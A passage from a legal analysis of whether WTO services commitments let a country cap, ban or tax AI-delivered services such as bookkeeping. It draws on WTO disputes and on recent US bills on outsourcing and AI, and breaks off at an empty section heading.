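Country A's best reply is that the scale of competition has changed. A promise to admit bookkeeping from abroad once exposed its accountants to a limited number of foreign bookkeepers, who each needed a salary and could serve only so many clients. A company that charges a tenth of the local price and can take on new clients without hiring exposes them to much more competition. But the United States raised a similar concern about gambling. Peng describes how it told the panel that the internet had brought explosive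 growth in online betting and greater risks of organized crime, money laundering, fraud and gambling by minors. These concerns did not narrow the American commitment. They matter more to the exceptions to the GATS and the procedure for withdrawing a commitment than to the meaning of a schedule.

The argument based on how a service is produced is stronger when the wording of an entry implies a human worker. If a state had opened its market to "the services of qualified translators", it could plausibly argue that an AI system is not a translator. The argument is less clear for professions that the law reserves for licensed people. A government might argue that "legal services" ordinarily means the work of lawyers, while its opponent might argue that the phrase describes advice and documents, regardless of who or what prepares them.

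Some AI services may have no counterpart from the 1990s. Peng asks how to tell a new way of supplying a service, which existing commitments cover, from a new service, which states would still have to negotiate over. AI bookkeeping is a new way of supplying an existing service, because businesses were already buying bookkeeping in 1994. It is harder to classify a system that monitors a company's accounts around the clock, renegotiates its supply contracts and moves its cash between banks without being asked.

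A schedule may still cover a service that is called "new". The WTO Appellate Body noted that the UN classification has a place for every service, if only in a residual category such as "other recreational services n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified). It also held that a reference to a broad code normally includes all the narrower codes below it. A state that committed to an entire group may therefore have opened its market to services that had no name at the time.

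### What states foresaw and what they wrote

Anuradha proposes a different test, in which a panel should ask whether the technology to deliver the service in the disputed way existed when the member made its commitment. If it did not, the panel should not presume that the commitment covers that way of delivering the service. She argues that any other approach would defeat the purpose of letting states choose which sectors to open. Her test would suit the developing countries that object to technological neutrality.

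Her main examples come from sectors where little could once be supplied from abroad. Canada and Argentina made full commitments on construction services under mode 1, perhaps with engineering designs and advice in mind. With 3D printing, a foreign company might one day do some of the construction from abroad. Kenya made a full mode 1 commitment on transport and may now find it difficult to regulate ride-hailing platforms such as Uber. States often left mode 1 open and put their restrictions under mode 3, because suppliers needed a local office anyway. A supplier that no longer needs one can avoid those restrictions.

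The effect could be large because 30% of mode 1 commitments have no limitations, according to Peng (2024), and most of these date from the 1990s. There is no obvious difference between developed and developing countries in how much they promised for mode 1, so the risk is not confined to one group. But the 30% covers only commitments that members made. They left many sectors out of their schedules, and a panel has no promise to extend in those sectors. Anuradha accepts that most members promised little in the 1990s, so a broad reading of the GATS may not restrict them much. She worries more about free trade agreements, in which many states have promised far more.

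The "Unbound*" entry, for supply that was not technically feasible, weakens her argument. Under the 1993 scheduling guidelines, it would count as "unbound" if the technology later arrived. The negotiators therefore knew that technology might change what suppliers could do from abroad, and a state that wrote "none" gave up the protection this entry offered.

The asterisk would not have helped with bookkeeping, though, because supply from abroad was already feasible in 1994, when accountants could serve foreign clients by post and fax. To keep AI out, a state would have had to limit its commitment to work done by people, and hardly any negotiator would have thought of that. This is the objecting states' fairest point, but the appeals body has not treated a lack of foresight as a reason to narrow a commitment.

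In the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, Japan reserved the right to restrict services that it could not have recognized when the agreement took effect, as well as services that were not then technically feasible through the relevant mode of supply. Peng traces this reservation to the Chinese music dispute, and Anuradha recommends that other governments consider a similar one. Japan would have had little need for the reservation if it trusted panels to leave unforeseen services out of its commitments.

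The following entries from WTO schedules show how members described their commitments and which later technologies have raised, or could raise, questions about what those commitments cover.

| WTO member | Sector in the schedule | What the member wrote | Later technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Other recreational services (except sporting) | "None" for market access in mode 1 | Online betting |
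| United States | Computer and related services | Covers all five W/120 computing headings, except airline reservation systems | AI sold as data processing |
| China | Sound recording distribution services | No national-treatment limits on contractual joint ventures in mode 3 | Music downloads |
| Taiwan | Cellular mobile phone services | No network generation specified | 5G |
| Canada and Argentina | Construction and related engineering | Full commitment in mode 1 | 3D printing of buildings |
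| Kenya | Transport | Full commitment in mode 1 | Ride-hailing platforms |

None of these descriptions requires that a person do the work. The American computing entry, which is especially relevant to AI companies, excludes one product by name, airline reservation systems, so the American negotiators knew how to exclude a technology when they wanted to. A company that sells access to a model as data processing could cite that exclusion as evidence that the entry covers the rest of the sector.

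Under the reasoning in the two disputes, country A's entry for "Bookkeeping services" most likely covers AI bookkeeping from country B. If the entry had been "Bookkeeping services performed by natural persons", country A could cap or ban AI bookkeeping without breaking either promise.

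## Caps, bans and rules that keep work for humans

Country A has promised both market access and national treatment for bookkeeping from abroad. If country B complained about the 30% cap, country A's natural defence would be that the cap applies equally to domestic and foreign AI. That might help under national treatment, but it is no defence under market access, because Article XVI of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* forbids the six kinds of limit it lists even when they restrict domestic firms just as much.

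A state that did not list such a limit in its schedule may not impose it later, nationally or in a single region, unless an exception applies. For each kind of limit, the table gives an example from the *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* and a version that a government might try to apply to AI bookkeeping.

| Limit in Article XVI:2 | Example from the guidelines | Possible version for AI |
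|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of suppliers | A yearly quota for foreign medical practitioners | Ten licences for AI bookkeeping companies |
| (b) Total value of transactions or assets | A ceiling on foreign banks' share of all bank assets | AI companies may sell at most $50 million of bookkeeping a year |
| (c) Number of operations or quantity of output | Less broadcasting time for foreign films | AI may prepare at most 30% of filings |
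| (d) Number of people a sector or supplier may employ | A ceiling on the share of foreign labour | An AI company may employ at most 20 people to check filings |
| (e) Legal form or joint venture | Foreign companies must establish subsidiaries | AI companies must form a joint venture with an accounting firm |
| (f) Foreign capital | A ceiling on foreign equity | Foreigners may own at most 49% of an AI bookkeeping company |

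### Why a ban can be a quota of zero

The list does not include complete bans, and the American laws in *US–Gambling* contained no numbers. The United States therefore argued that these laws could not be limits "in the form of" numerical quotas. The panel replied that a ban on remote gambling limits the number of suppliers and operations to zero.

The WTO appeals body agreed. It reasoned that the negotiators cannot have had a rigid form in mind, because Article XVI:2(a) also mentions monopolies and exclusive suppliers, which the treaty defines to include arrangements that exist only "in effect". Zero is a quantity, just as a tariff ceiling of zero is still a ceiling. The 1993 scheduling guidelines also described nationality requirements as "equivalent to zero quota". The panel had called the American reading absurd, because a law that prohibited all foreign services would fall outside Article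 XVI simply because it stated no number.

Many lawyers dislike this ruling. ASIL's commentary objects that the appeals body "stretched" the treaty's references to form and numbers to cover even rules on how to supply gambling, such as a requirement to do it face to face. A comment for the American Law Institute's project on WTO case law compares the ban to an entry exam for lawyers or a minimum-capital rule for banks. Both keep some suppliers out, but few people would call them quotas. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, defends the appeals body against the charge that it judged the laws by their effects, but argues that a ban on both domestic and foreign supply is not a quota under Article XVI.

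The critics are right that such a ban looks more like regulation than protection, but later panels usually follow the appeals body. A government planning to ban AI services should therefore expect the argument that its ban is a quota of zero.

Suppose that country A banned AI bookkeeping. The ban would close part of the bookkeeping sector, but human bookkeepers in country B could still serve clients in country A by email, so the rest of the sector and every means of delivery would stay open. If a full commitment covers every service within a sector, as the gambling panel found, a state that has made one may not reduce the supply of any of those services to zero.

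Country A would reply that it was regulating how bookkeepers work, and that clients could still buy as much bookkeeping as they wanted. The United States lost the gambling case even though it could have made a similar argument, since people could still bet in person. A full ban on AI supply would therefore probably breach both XVI:2(a) and XVI:2(c). This conclusion extends the 2005 ruling, which concerned delivery, and a panel that shared the critics' doubts might not go that far.

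### The 30% cap

Country A proposes a cap, which fits the wording of XVI:2(c) better than a ban does because it limits a unit of output that officials can count, the filing. If businesses in country A make one million filings a year and AI prepares 450,000 of them, the cap would allow AI to prepare only 300,000. People would have to take over the other 150,000, which clients had chosen to give to AI. Once AI providers reached the cap, the company in country B would have to turn work away until the next year.

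Country A could object that a percentage is not a quota "expressed in terms of designated numerical units" under XVI:2(c). The United States had proposed a similarly strict reading, and the appeals body observed that it would exclude limits expressed as a percentage or in words such as "a majority". The appeals body did not have to rule on a percentage cap, but it clearly did not think this exclusion supported the American reading. The guidelines also say that governments should express numerical ceilings in absolute numbers or percentages.

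A better objection is that the cap does not limit the total quantity of bookkeeping, since clients may order as many filings as they like as long as people prepare enough of them. This objection fails if a panel accepts that a commitment protects each part of a sector. If reducing AI bookkeeping to zero is a quota, so is holding it to 30%, which is the more ordinary kind of quota. The appeals body acknowledged that the drafters had ceilings above zero in mind.

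Country A might then reword the rule so that people must prepare at least 70% of filings. According to the guidelines, the quantitative limits in Article XVI are maximums, and minimum requirements fall outside the article. But if either AI or people prepare every filing, this minimum limits AI to 30% of them. The appeals body cared more about whether a limit was quantitative than about its form, so the new wording would probably not help.

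Finally, country A could argue that AI is an input to bookkeeping, like electricity or office space, since a footnote excludes measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services" from XVI:2(c). But the cap counts finished filings, so a company that used twice as much AI on each filing would be no closer to the limit. The 30% cap therefore most likely breaches country A's market-access promise.

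### Limits on licences, computing power and staff

If country A issued only ten licences for AI bookkeeping companies, its defence would be even weaker. A fixed limit on the number of suppliers is the clearest breach of Article XVI:2(a), even if foreign companies won all ten licences. An economic needs test would also breach it.

Country A may still require a licence if every company that meets the standards can get one. Article XVI does not cover licensing conditions such as financial soundness unless they contain one of the six limits. The guidelines advise against schedule entries that leave licences to officials' discretion, because a supplier then cannot know whether it has a right to enter the market.

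Country A could instead limit the computing power each provider may use per month to serve clients there. This ceiling has a better chance than the cap on AI filings of falling outside XVI:2(c), because computing power is an input to the service and the footnote excludes limits on inputs. The exclusion should apply even if the ceiling reduced the number of AI filings as much as the cap would.

However, the footnote applies only to XVI:2(c), so a ceiling on the total value of the servers that AI companies own could still be a limit on assets under XVI:2(b). A panel might also treat a ceiling as a ban if it were so low that no AI system could do bookkeeping.

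One company's input may also be another's output. When an accounting firm builds its product on a model from country B, the firm buys computing and the model's owner sells it. If country A had made a full commitment on data processing, its ceiling on computing power could be both a permitted limit on the accounting firm's inputs and a forbidden limit on the model owner's output. A ceiling on tokens would raise the same problem, because tokens are also an input for the accounting firm and an output for the model's owner.

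Article XVI restricts minimum staffing rules less than any other design. Article XVI:2(d) covers limits on the total number of people that a sector or supplier "may employ", so it forbids maximum staffing levels but not minimum ones. The negotiators were presumably thinking of states that wanted to keep foreign workers out, and had no reason to worry about companies that needed hardly any workers.

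Suppose country A required every bookkeeping company to employ one qualified bookkeeper for every 50 clients. The company in country B charges each client $40 a month, so 50 clients would bring in $2,000, which might not cover a single salary. A local accountant who charges $400 would earn $20,000 from the same number of clients. Country B could argue that the ratio limits output, but the company could take on any number of clients by hiring more people. A staffing rule could therefore protect accountants' jobs as effectively as the cap and still comply with Article XVI. If the staff had to live in country A, national treatment would become the main issue.

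### Quotas and quality rules

A state that avoids all six limits still has to comply with Article VI, on domestic regulation. Its most important tests apply to licensing requirements, qualification requirements and technical standards in committed sectors. These are the usual tools for controlling the quality of a service.

The negotiators knew that quotas and quality rules would be hard to separate. Minutes from 1991, which the appeals body quoted, note the difficulty of knowing "where the line should be drawn between quantitative and qualitative measures". The appeals body declined to draw it in the abstract. The guidelines offer a workable test, which is that the criteria in Article XVI do not relate to the quality of the service or the supplier's ability to provide it. A rule that only 500 people may practise accountancy is therefore a quota, while an exam is a quality rule even if only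 500 people pass it.

Under Article VI:5, a government that challenges a quality rule has a lot to prove. It must show that the rule nullifies or impairs a commitment and that it fails at least one of the following criteria:

- The rule must rest on objective and transparent criteria, such as competence.
- It must be no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service.
- A licensing procedure must not in itself restrict supply.

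The complaining government must also show that nobody could reasonably have expected such a rule when the other state made its commitment. This condition protects many rules that were already common in the 1990s.

Article VI:5 was meant to apply only until members negotiated the fuller rules, or "disciplines", required by Article VI:4. In 1998 they adopted disciplines for accountancy that barred regulation more trade-restrictive than necessary, but these never took legal effect. In 2021 about 70 members agreed to add broader disciplines to their own schedules, and these began to take effect in 2024. They mostly cover procedure, such as clear criteria, reasonable fees and timely decisions, and contain no general necessity test. They would therefore help an AI company that was waiting for a licensing decision more than one that objected to needing a licence.

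### A licensed accountant's signature

Instead of the cap, Country A could require a licensed accountant to check and sign every filing that AI prepares. AI could then prepare all one million filings. This requirement sets no maximum and concerns who is competent to approve the work, so it belongs with the quality rules.

Country B could still argue that the check is more burdensome than necessary. If AI filings often contained errors that clients could not spot, country A could easily defend the check. If AI made fewer errors than accountants do, country B could suggest a less costly safeguard, such as checking a sample of filings or requiring the company to carry insurance.

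Country B would then have to address expectations, and could argue that nobody in 1994 expected rules on AI. Country A could reply that professional sign-off was already a familiar requirement, which it was only extending to a new kind of preparer. This reply would be convincing if country A also required accountants to sign filings prepared by unlicensed human staff, but much weaker if it required a signature only for AI work.

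Some versions of the signing duty could amount to a quota. If only citizens could sign, the nationality requirement would count as a zero quota under the guidelines. Article VI:6 also requires adequate procedures for verifying the competence of foreign professionals, so accountants from country B would need a way to qualify. Or suppose country A had 10,000 accountants and let each sign at most 30 AI filings a year. Together they could sign 300,000, the same number the cap would allow. Country A would have to show that an accountant could not properly check more than 30.

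The Illinois therapy law is harder to classify than a signature rule. Its requirement that a licensed professional conduct therapy resembles an ordinary qualification requirement, but it leaves a company that sells only a therapy chatbot with nothing to sell. Because a signature rule still leaves a company with a product, the Illinois law is more vulnerable to the zero-quota argument after *US–Gambling*, if an American commitment covers the service.

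### The Keep Call Centers in America Act

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would protect human work without setting a cap. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it on 29 July 2025, and it went to the commerce committee. A companion bill of the same name followed in the House of Representatives on 12 August. In *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, Senator Gallego's office presents the proposal as a way to preserve American jobs and protect access to good customer service.

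Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. PolicySoup's tracker page, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, listed the Senate bill as still in committee in June 2026. An October 2026 episode of the America's Work Force Union Podcast, *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, still treated it as a proposal. According to the episode's description, Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

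Much of the bill concerns work that employers send abroad. An employer with at least 50 call-centre workers would have to give 120 days' notice before moving abroad at least 30% of the work of a call centre or one of its units. The Labor Department would put the employer on a public list for up to five years. Employers on the list generally could not get new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years, and those that already had them would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the amount received.

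A government challenging the bill would first have to find an American commitment that covers customer support, and the W/120 sector list has no entry for call centres. Even with a full commitment, Article XVI would be of little use against the grant rule. Unlike country A's cap, the 30% figure only triggers penalties. An employer that accepted the penalties could send all its calls abroad, so the bill sets no maximum for foreign call centres.

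The bill is stricter about federal contracts and would require all call-centre work under them to be done inside the United States. That requirement would look like a zero quota on supply from abroad, but Article XIII exempts government purchasing for official purposes from the market-access rules.

The AI provisions would apply to American and foreign AI alike. A business that uses AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each communication and, if the customer asked, immediately transfer the customer to a human in the United States. AI could still answer every call, and customers would decide how many reached a person. The business would need some human staff, but Article XVI does not cover minimum requirements like this one. An airline, for example, could buy AI support from abroad and keep a small American team for transfers. A foreign government would have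 more reason to object to the requirement that the human be in the United States, which raises a question of equal treatment.

Chen imagines a much stronger "human-first" rule for call centres, under which people handle all customer interactions and AI may only assist them under supervision. Chen considers whether this would discriminate against a foreign company that sells a fully automated system. If the state had made a full commitment on call-centre services from abroad, that company's government could also challenge the rule under Article XVI without proving discrimination, because the rule would reduce fully automated service to zero.

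## Whether AI work and human work count as like services

Country A's 10% tax on AI bookkeeping sets no quota, so country B would have little chance of defeating it under market access. Country B would rely on national treatment. It would first have to prove that the company's AI bookkeeping is "like" the bookkeeping that domestic suppliers sell, which roughly means that the two compete for the same clients. It would then have to prove that country A treats the foreign service or its supplier less favourably. A most-favoured-nation claim under Article II has the same two steps, but the comparison is with services and suppliers from a third country.

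Likeness could decide the case, because the tax applies to domestic and foreign AI at the same rate. If a panel compares the company in country B only with AI companies in country A, the claim fails because they all pay 10%. If the panel also compares it with local accountants, who don't pay the tax, country B has an arguable claim.

Cossy (2006), in *Determining "likeness" under the GATS*, called likeness "uncharted territory". Services are hard to compare because they are intangible, suppliers often tailor them to the client, and the product is hard to separate from how it is produced. Cossy, who worked at the WTO, also points out that Article XVII protects only "like" services, whereas the goods rules also mention "directly competitive" products. A foreign service that competes only loosely with a domestic one may therefore have no protection.

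### Argentina–Financial Services

*Argentina–Financial Services* (2016), a WTO Appellate Body decision, is the leading ruling on both steps. Argentina classed countries as "cooperative" if they had agreed to exchange tax information with it or had begun negotiating an agreement, and as "non-cooperative" otherwise. It departed from this rule after the WTO had set up a panel to hear Panama's complaint, when it moved Panama to the cooperative list although the two countries had no agreement and were not negotiating one.

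Panama challenged eight Argentine measures that put non-cooperative countries at a disadvantage. One was a tax on interest that local borrowers paid to foreign lenders. The rate was always 35%, but Argentina presumed that 43% of the interest was profit if the lender was in a cooperative country and 100% if it was not. On $1,000 of interest, the tax was therefore $150.50 for the first lender and $350 for the second. Three more tax measures covered incoming funds, the valuation of transactions and the timing of deductions. The other four restricted reinsurance, access to the capital market, the registration of branches and purchases of foreign currency.

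The panel found that all eight measures breached most-favoured-nation treatment. Panama had also challenged three of the tax measures under national treatment, but the panel rejected that claim. It reasoned that these measures only cancelled out an advantage that suppliers gained from tax secrecy. The appeals body reversed both conclusions because the panel had not properly established likeness.

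Under the WTO Appellate Body's test, likeness depends on the competitive relationship between the services and suppliers. A panel may adapt the criteria used for goods, such as the service's characteristics, its uses, customers' preferences and its classification under the UN codes. These criteria help the panel weigh the evidence, and it may consider others. The panel should consider the service and the supplier together, giving more weight to whichever matters more to competition in the case. Some competition is not always enough to establish likeness, since services can be closer or more distant substitutes and the ruling does not define how close they must be.

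A complaining government can sometimes skip this analysis. If a measure distinguishes between services exclusively by origin, a panel may presume likeness, because there are or could be two services that differ only in where they come from. The defending government can rebut the presumption by showing that the measure rests on something else, or that some other factor affects competition. In Panama's case against Argentina, the panel found that Argentina's distinction was "due to" origin but not that it was exclusively so, and it should therefore have examined the evidence on competition. The appeals body did not decide whether the services were like, which left Panama without a finding in its favour.

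The appeals body ruled on the second step anyway, because the point mattered for later cases. Once two services are like, the only remaining question is whether the measure shifts the conditions of competition against the foreign one. The panel had thought a good regulatory reason could "convert" less favourable treatment into acceptable treatment. The appeals body rejected this because the GATS has separate exceptions for such reasons and lets states limit their promises in advance.

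Country A therefore could not defend its tax at the second step by saying that it wanted to save accountants' jobs. This gives governments a strong incentive to dispute likeness. A concern about AI errors, for example, might help country A do so if it could show that clients choose their bookkeepers with that concern in mind.

### Foreign AI and domestic AI

If country A taxed only foreign AI bookkeeping companies, a panel could presume that foreign and domestic AI bookkeeping are like services. The Keep Call Centers in America Act comes close to this kind of distinction by origin, because it would require the human who takes over a call from AI to be in the United States. An agent in Manila could differ from one in Ohio only in location.

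A rule imposing extra checks on AI trained abroad would need a fuller analysis, because where an AI is trained may affect its quality. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, calls this "AI's Kangaroo Problem", after a Volvo system for detecting large animals that at first failed to recognise kangaroos because they jump. A bookkeeping system trained on country B's tax code might misread a deduction in country A.

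But this is a reason to test the system, and would not make every foreign system unlike every domestic one. If the company in country B has adapted its product to local tax law, its clients get the same service a domestic AI company would provide. Chander supports close monitoring of foreign AI but warns that imposing stricter duties on foreign firms than on domestic ones will invite a discrimination claim. Country A would be safer if it set one accuracy test for all systems.

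### AI work and human work

Chen compares an AI translation tool with a human translator. They work differently, but each gives the customer a translated text, and the human translator may use the same tool. Chen also compares an AI chatbot with a call-centre agent. Both answer questions and solve problems in real time, so customers may receive much the same service from either.

On this view, the method of production should not matter if customers do not care about it. Trade law does not distinguish between company decisions made by one employee and those made by a committee, so it may seem odd to distinguish between those made by a person and those made by a model. AI and human bookkeeping also have the same use and most likely the same UN classification code. Country B's best evidence, though, is that local accountants are losing clients to AI.

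Customers may, however, be buying more than the finished document. Chander notes that regulators of services often look at the provider and the process because quality is hard to see in the result. For example, a client cannot easily tell from a set of accounts whether the accountant followed professional standards. AI also works without human judgment and at a much larger scale, and some people worry about who will answer for its decisions. A business that pays an accountant $400 may be paying partly for someone who knows the firm, can explain a figure to the tax office and could lose a licence for careless work.

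Liability is the weaker part of this reply, since an AI company can also accept liability and carry insurance. Trust and preference could matter more, but country A would need evidence of what clients choose. A survey in which clients said they preferred a human would prove little if half of them switched to AI when it cost a tenth as much. Preferences also vary among customers, as Chen observes.

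The price gap could support either side. Country B would argue that clients switch to AI because it is cheaper, which shows that the two services compete. Country A might find that most of the company's clients used to keep their own books and had never hired an accountant. In that case, the $40 product would compete mainly with owners doing their own bookkeeping in spreadsheets, and the $400 service might belong to a different part of the market.

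It is also somewhat unclear how much the supplier should count when it is abroad. Cossy quotes a passage in the WTO's scheduling guidelines under which a state need not extend national treatment to suppliers located in another member's territory, and asks whether this means that only the service matters in cross-border supply. That reading would help country B, because the panel would compare two sets of books and disregard the accountant's licence. The 2016 ruling makes that reading less likely, since it treats both service and supplier as relevant in every case, though to varying degrees.

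A similar question arose before the panel in *US–Gambling*. The United States argued that online casinos were unlike physical ones because a software algorithm, rather than the movement of a wheel or dice, produced the result. The panel decided the case on other grounds and did not rule on this argument.

Chen thinks there is a strong argument that human and AI services are not alike, but expects it to weaken as AI output comes to resemble professional work. For bookkeeping and routine translation, it already seems better to conclude that they are alike, because customers mainly want an accurate document. The argument that they differ is stronger for psychotherapy, where contact with another person may be much of what the client is paying for.

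Chen points out that governments protect human workers from AI precisely because the two compete. If country A's finance minister tells parliament that AI is taking accountants' clients, country B can quote the speech as evidence of likeness. It can also quote the text of a law that gives job protection as its aim.

This concession does not settle the matter, because two services can compete without being close enough to count as like. But a government would struggle to argue that AI threatens an entire profession and also that it is only a distant substitute. The government would be more consistent if it based the measure on a problem specific to AI, such as undetected errors, rather than on job protection. The measure would then have to fit that problem, and a 10% tax does not reduce errors.

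### Fully automated and supervised AI

Chen's "human-first" rule for call centres also raises the question of whether supervised and fully automated AI are like services, which Chen treats as a most-favoured-nation issue. If companies in country B sell automated customer support and companies in country C sell AI that works under human supervision, country B could complain that the rule favours country C, even if the state with the rule had made no commitment on call centres.

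AI call services with and without a human supervisor are probably closer to each other than AI work is to human work. Both might use the same model, and a caller might not know whether a supervisor was listening. Whether they count as like services would depend on what the supervisor does. If supervisors corrected one answer in five, customers would get a noticeably different service, but if they hardly ever stepped in, it would be hard to find a difference that affected competition.

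Country B would still have to show less favourable treatment. If companies from every country sold both kinds of support, the rule would burden a type of product without favouring any country. A claim therefore depends on which countries' companies sell each kind, as it does for a tax on AI alone.

### Discrimination in fact

A law discriminates in fact when it puts foreign services or suppliers at a disadvantage without mentioning nationality. Article XVII expressly covers this through its rule on identical treatment. Article II has no such wording, but the WTO Appellate Body held in *EC–Bananas III* (1997) that Article II also covers discrimination in fact, because governments could otherwise easily design measures to get around it.

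The European Communities charged a lower tariff on a fixed quantity of bananas and licensed companies to import at that rate. For bananas from outside its traditional suppliers, mostly from Latin America, it reserved 30% of the licences for companies that had marketed European bananas or traditional imports from certain African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) countries. The rule classified companies by what they had traded, regardless of who owned them. But most of the complaining countries' companies had traded mainly Latin American fruit, and most of the companies that benefited were European or from those ACP countries. The appeals body agreed with the panel that the rule breached national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment.

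Another rule reserved a share of the licences for companies that ripen bananas. This rule, too, breached national treatment. The European Communities' own statistics suggested that European interests controlled 74% to 80% of the ripeners. The European Communities argued that it wanted to protect ripeners from powerful importers, whatever their nationality. It added that foreign companies could limit the harm through their own commercial choices, such as trading in European bananas too or paying to have their fruit ripened under contract. The WTO Appellate Body did not accept that these aims or effects were relevant.

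A tax on AI bookkeeping could follow the same pattern, burdening a category that includes most foreign suppliers and sparing one that is mostly domestic. Chander gives a similar example, in which foreign insurers use AI, domestic insurers do not, and the country bans automated decisions on insurance cover. After the banana ruling, the country could not rely much on the argument that foreign insurers were free to hire people.

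Country A might invoke a footnote to Article XVII, under which states need not compensate for "inherent competitive disadvantages" that result from a service's or supplier's foreign character. For example, clients in country A may distrust a company with no local office, and the government does not have to reassure them. But in the 2016 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body distinguished such disadvantages from those that the challenged measure causes. The tax raises the price from $40 to $44, so the footnote would not excuse it.

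### How market shares affect the claim

AI prepares 450,000 of country A's one million filings a year, and people prepare the other 550,000. If foreign suppliers provide 90% of the AI filings and 5% of the human ones, they provide 405,000 AI filings and 27,500 human filings. Domestic suppliers provide the remaining 45,000 AI filings and 522,500 human filings. The tax then falls on 405,000 of the 432,500 foreign filings (94%), but on only 45,000 of the 567,500 domestic ones (8%).

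The table varies the foreign shares and keeps the number of AI filings the same. It assumes that AI and human bookkeeping are like.

| Foreign share of AI filings | Foreign share of human filings | Foreign filings taxed | Domestic filings taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 94% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 89% | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 62% | 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 60% | 14% |

Country B's claim is strongest in the first row, which resembles the banana case. The claim weakens as domestic companies take more of the AI market, because country A can show that its own firms pay much of the tax. A large foreign share of human bookkeeping also weakens it, since the exemption for human work then helps many foreign suppliers. The difference disappears when foreigners have the same share of AI filings as of human filings.

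Neither the 1997 nor the 2016 ruling sets a percentage at which a difference becomes discrimination, so the middle rows are hard to judge. The result also depends on whether the panel measures sales by number of filings or by fees. If it uses fees, and a human filing costs ten times as much as an AI filing, the tax in the first row falls on 60% of foreign sales and less than 1% of domestic ones.

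Country B would probably not have to prove that its company lost sales. In the goods part of the banana ruling, the appeals body followed an earlier decision that equal treatment protects competitive opportunities rather than export volumes. Market shares can still change during a dispute. The European Communities objected that the figures against it dated from 1992, before the GATS took effect, but lost because the panel had found that the discrimination continued afterwards. Country A could argue that old figures no longer described the market if its own AI industry grew quickly.

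All of these calculations depend on likeness. If a panel found that AI and human bookkeeping were not like services, it would compare foreign AI bookkeeping only with domestic AI bookkeeping, and the tax would fall on 100% of each. If country A had no AI bookkeeping companies, the panel might have nothing to compare the foreign services with. Cossy reports that the panel in *Canada–Autos*, a dispute from 2000, found no breach of national treatment where there were no like domestic suppliers.

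Country B could also compare its exports with those of another foreign country. Suppose country C's bookkeepers serve clients in country A over the internet and do the work themselves. The tax would fall on country B's AI services but not on the work of country C's bookkeepers, which could breach the most-favoured-nation obligation if the two services are like.

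## Taxes on AI-delivered services

The GATS lets governments tax services at any rate, and Article XVI's list of forbidden limits does not include taxes, so Country B cannot object to the 10% tax merely because it is a tax. But where a state has promised national treatment in a sector, it may not tax foreign services or suppliers more heavily than like domestic ones. Country A made no such promise for legal services from abroad, which it marked "unbound", so it could charge 50% on foreign AI legal advice and nothing on domestic advice, as long as it treated all foreign countries alike.

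The GATS also does not settle which country may tax a service that crosses a border. Mavroidis (2020), in *Digital Taxes, Tax Discrimination and Trade in Services*, calls jurisdiction the "missing link" in the agreement. The GATS does not stop a country from taxing a company that has no office or staff there. Any obstacle would come from tax treaties, in which two countries divide the right to tax income so that companies do not pay twice.

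A tax on the customer can breach national treatment just as a tax on the seller can, because the GATS covers measures on the purchase, payment or use of a service. One bill in the US Congress would tax American businesses that buy from foreign suppliers, and another would tax AI companies. Like the call-centre bill, both will lapse when the current Congress ends.

### The HIRE Act

Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (HIRE Act) in the U.S. Congress in September 2025. The bill targets companies that send work abroad and does not mention AI. It would put a 25% excise tax on "outsourcing payments", meaning payments by an American business to a foreign person for labour or services that "directly or indirectly" benefit consumers in the United States. The business could not deduct the tax or the payment from its taxable income.

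For a profitable business that pays the 21% federal corporate rate, the two penalties add up as follows.

| Per $100 of services | American supplier | Foreign supplier under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the supplier | $100 | $100 |
| Excise tax | $0 | $25 |
| Income tax saved through the deduction | $21 | $0 |
| Cost after tax | $79 | $125 |

The bill would therefore raise the after-tax cost of $100 of foreign services by $46, or 58%. A foreign supplier could charge no more than $63.20 to compete with an American one that charges $100. Cole, in *An “Outsourcing Tax” Is a Misguided Approach to Global Business*, calls this triple taxation, because the supplier's own country also taxes its income.

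If a service benefits consumers in several countries, only the American share counts. If that share is 60%, the added cost would be $27.60 per $100.

Fees to a foreign AI provider fit the definition, because it covers "any premium, fee, royalty, service charge, or other payment" for labour or services, and a foreign company is a foreign person. An American retailer that paid a company in Toronto for AI customer support would owe the same 25% as one that paid for human agents in Manila. It would owe the tax even if the alternative had been American AI and no American job was at stake, while a retailer that replaced its American staff with American AI would owe nothing.

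The tax would not apply to some AI purchases. A person who subscribes to a foreign chatbot for private use would not owe it, because the payment is not made in the course of business. If the company in Toronto sold through an American subsidiary, the retailer would not owe it either, because it would be paying an American company. But the subsidiary would owe the tax on what it paid the Toronto company to run the model, since the bill has no exception for payments to foreign affiliates (McDermott, *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*, 2025).

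Back-office AI is harder to classify. AI bookkeeping for an American shoe shop benefits the shop, and perhaps its customers "indirectly". McDermott, a law firm, says the bill leaves open what counts as a benefit to consumers and how to prove it. Cole describes an engineer who predicts which machines in a data centre will fail. The company knows where the engineer lives, but the machines may serve any product and any customer. A fee for a general AI model raises the same problem, because one payment may cover thousands of unrelated tasks.

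The bill is an easier case under trade law than country A's tax because it distinguishes between suppliers by origin. A panel could presume that foreign and American AI services are "like", and would not have to compare AI with human work. The bill would then breach national treatment wherever the United States has made a full commitment on supply from abroad. A foreign company that sells access to a model by the token could rely on the American commitment on data processing. A company that sells finished customer support would first have to find an entry in the American schedule of commitments that covers that service.

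The United States already has a smaller tax of this kind, on insurance premiums paid to foreign insurers, and listed it in its GATS schedule as a limit on national treatment. It would have had little reason to list the tax if national treatment allowed such taxes.

An attempt to pass the HIRE Act by unanimous consent in the Senate failed. Cole warns that the bill could encourage other countries to copy it, which would hurt the United States because it exports more services than it imports. A foreign copy would raise the cost of American AI in the same way.

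### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

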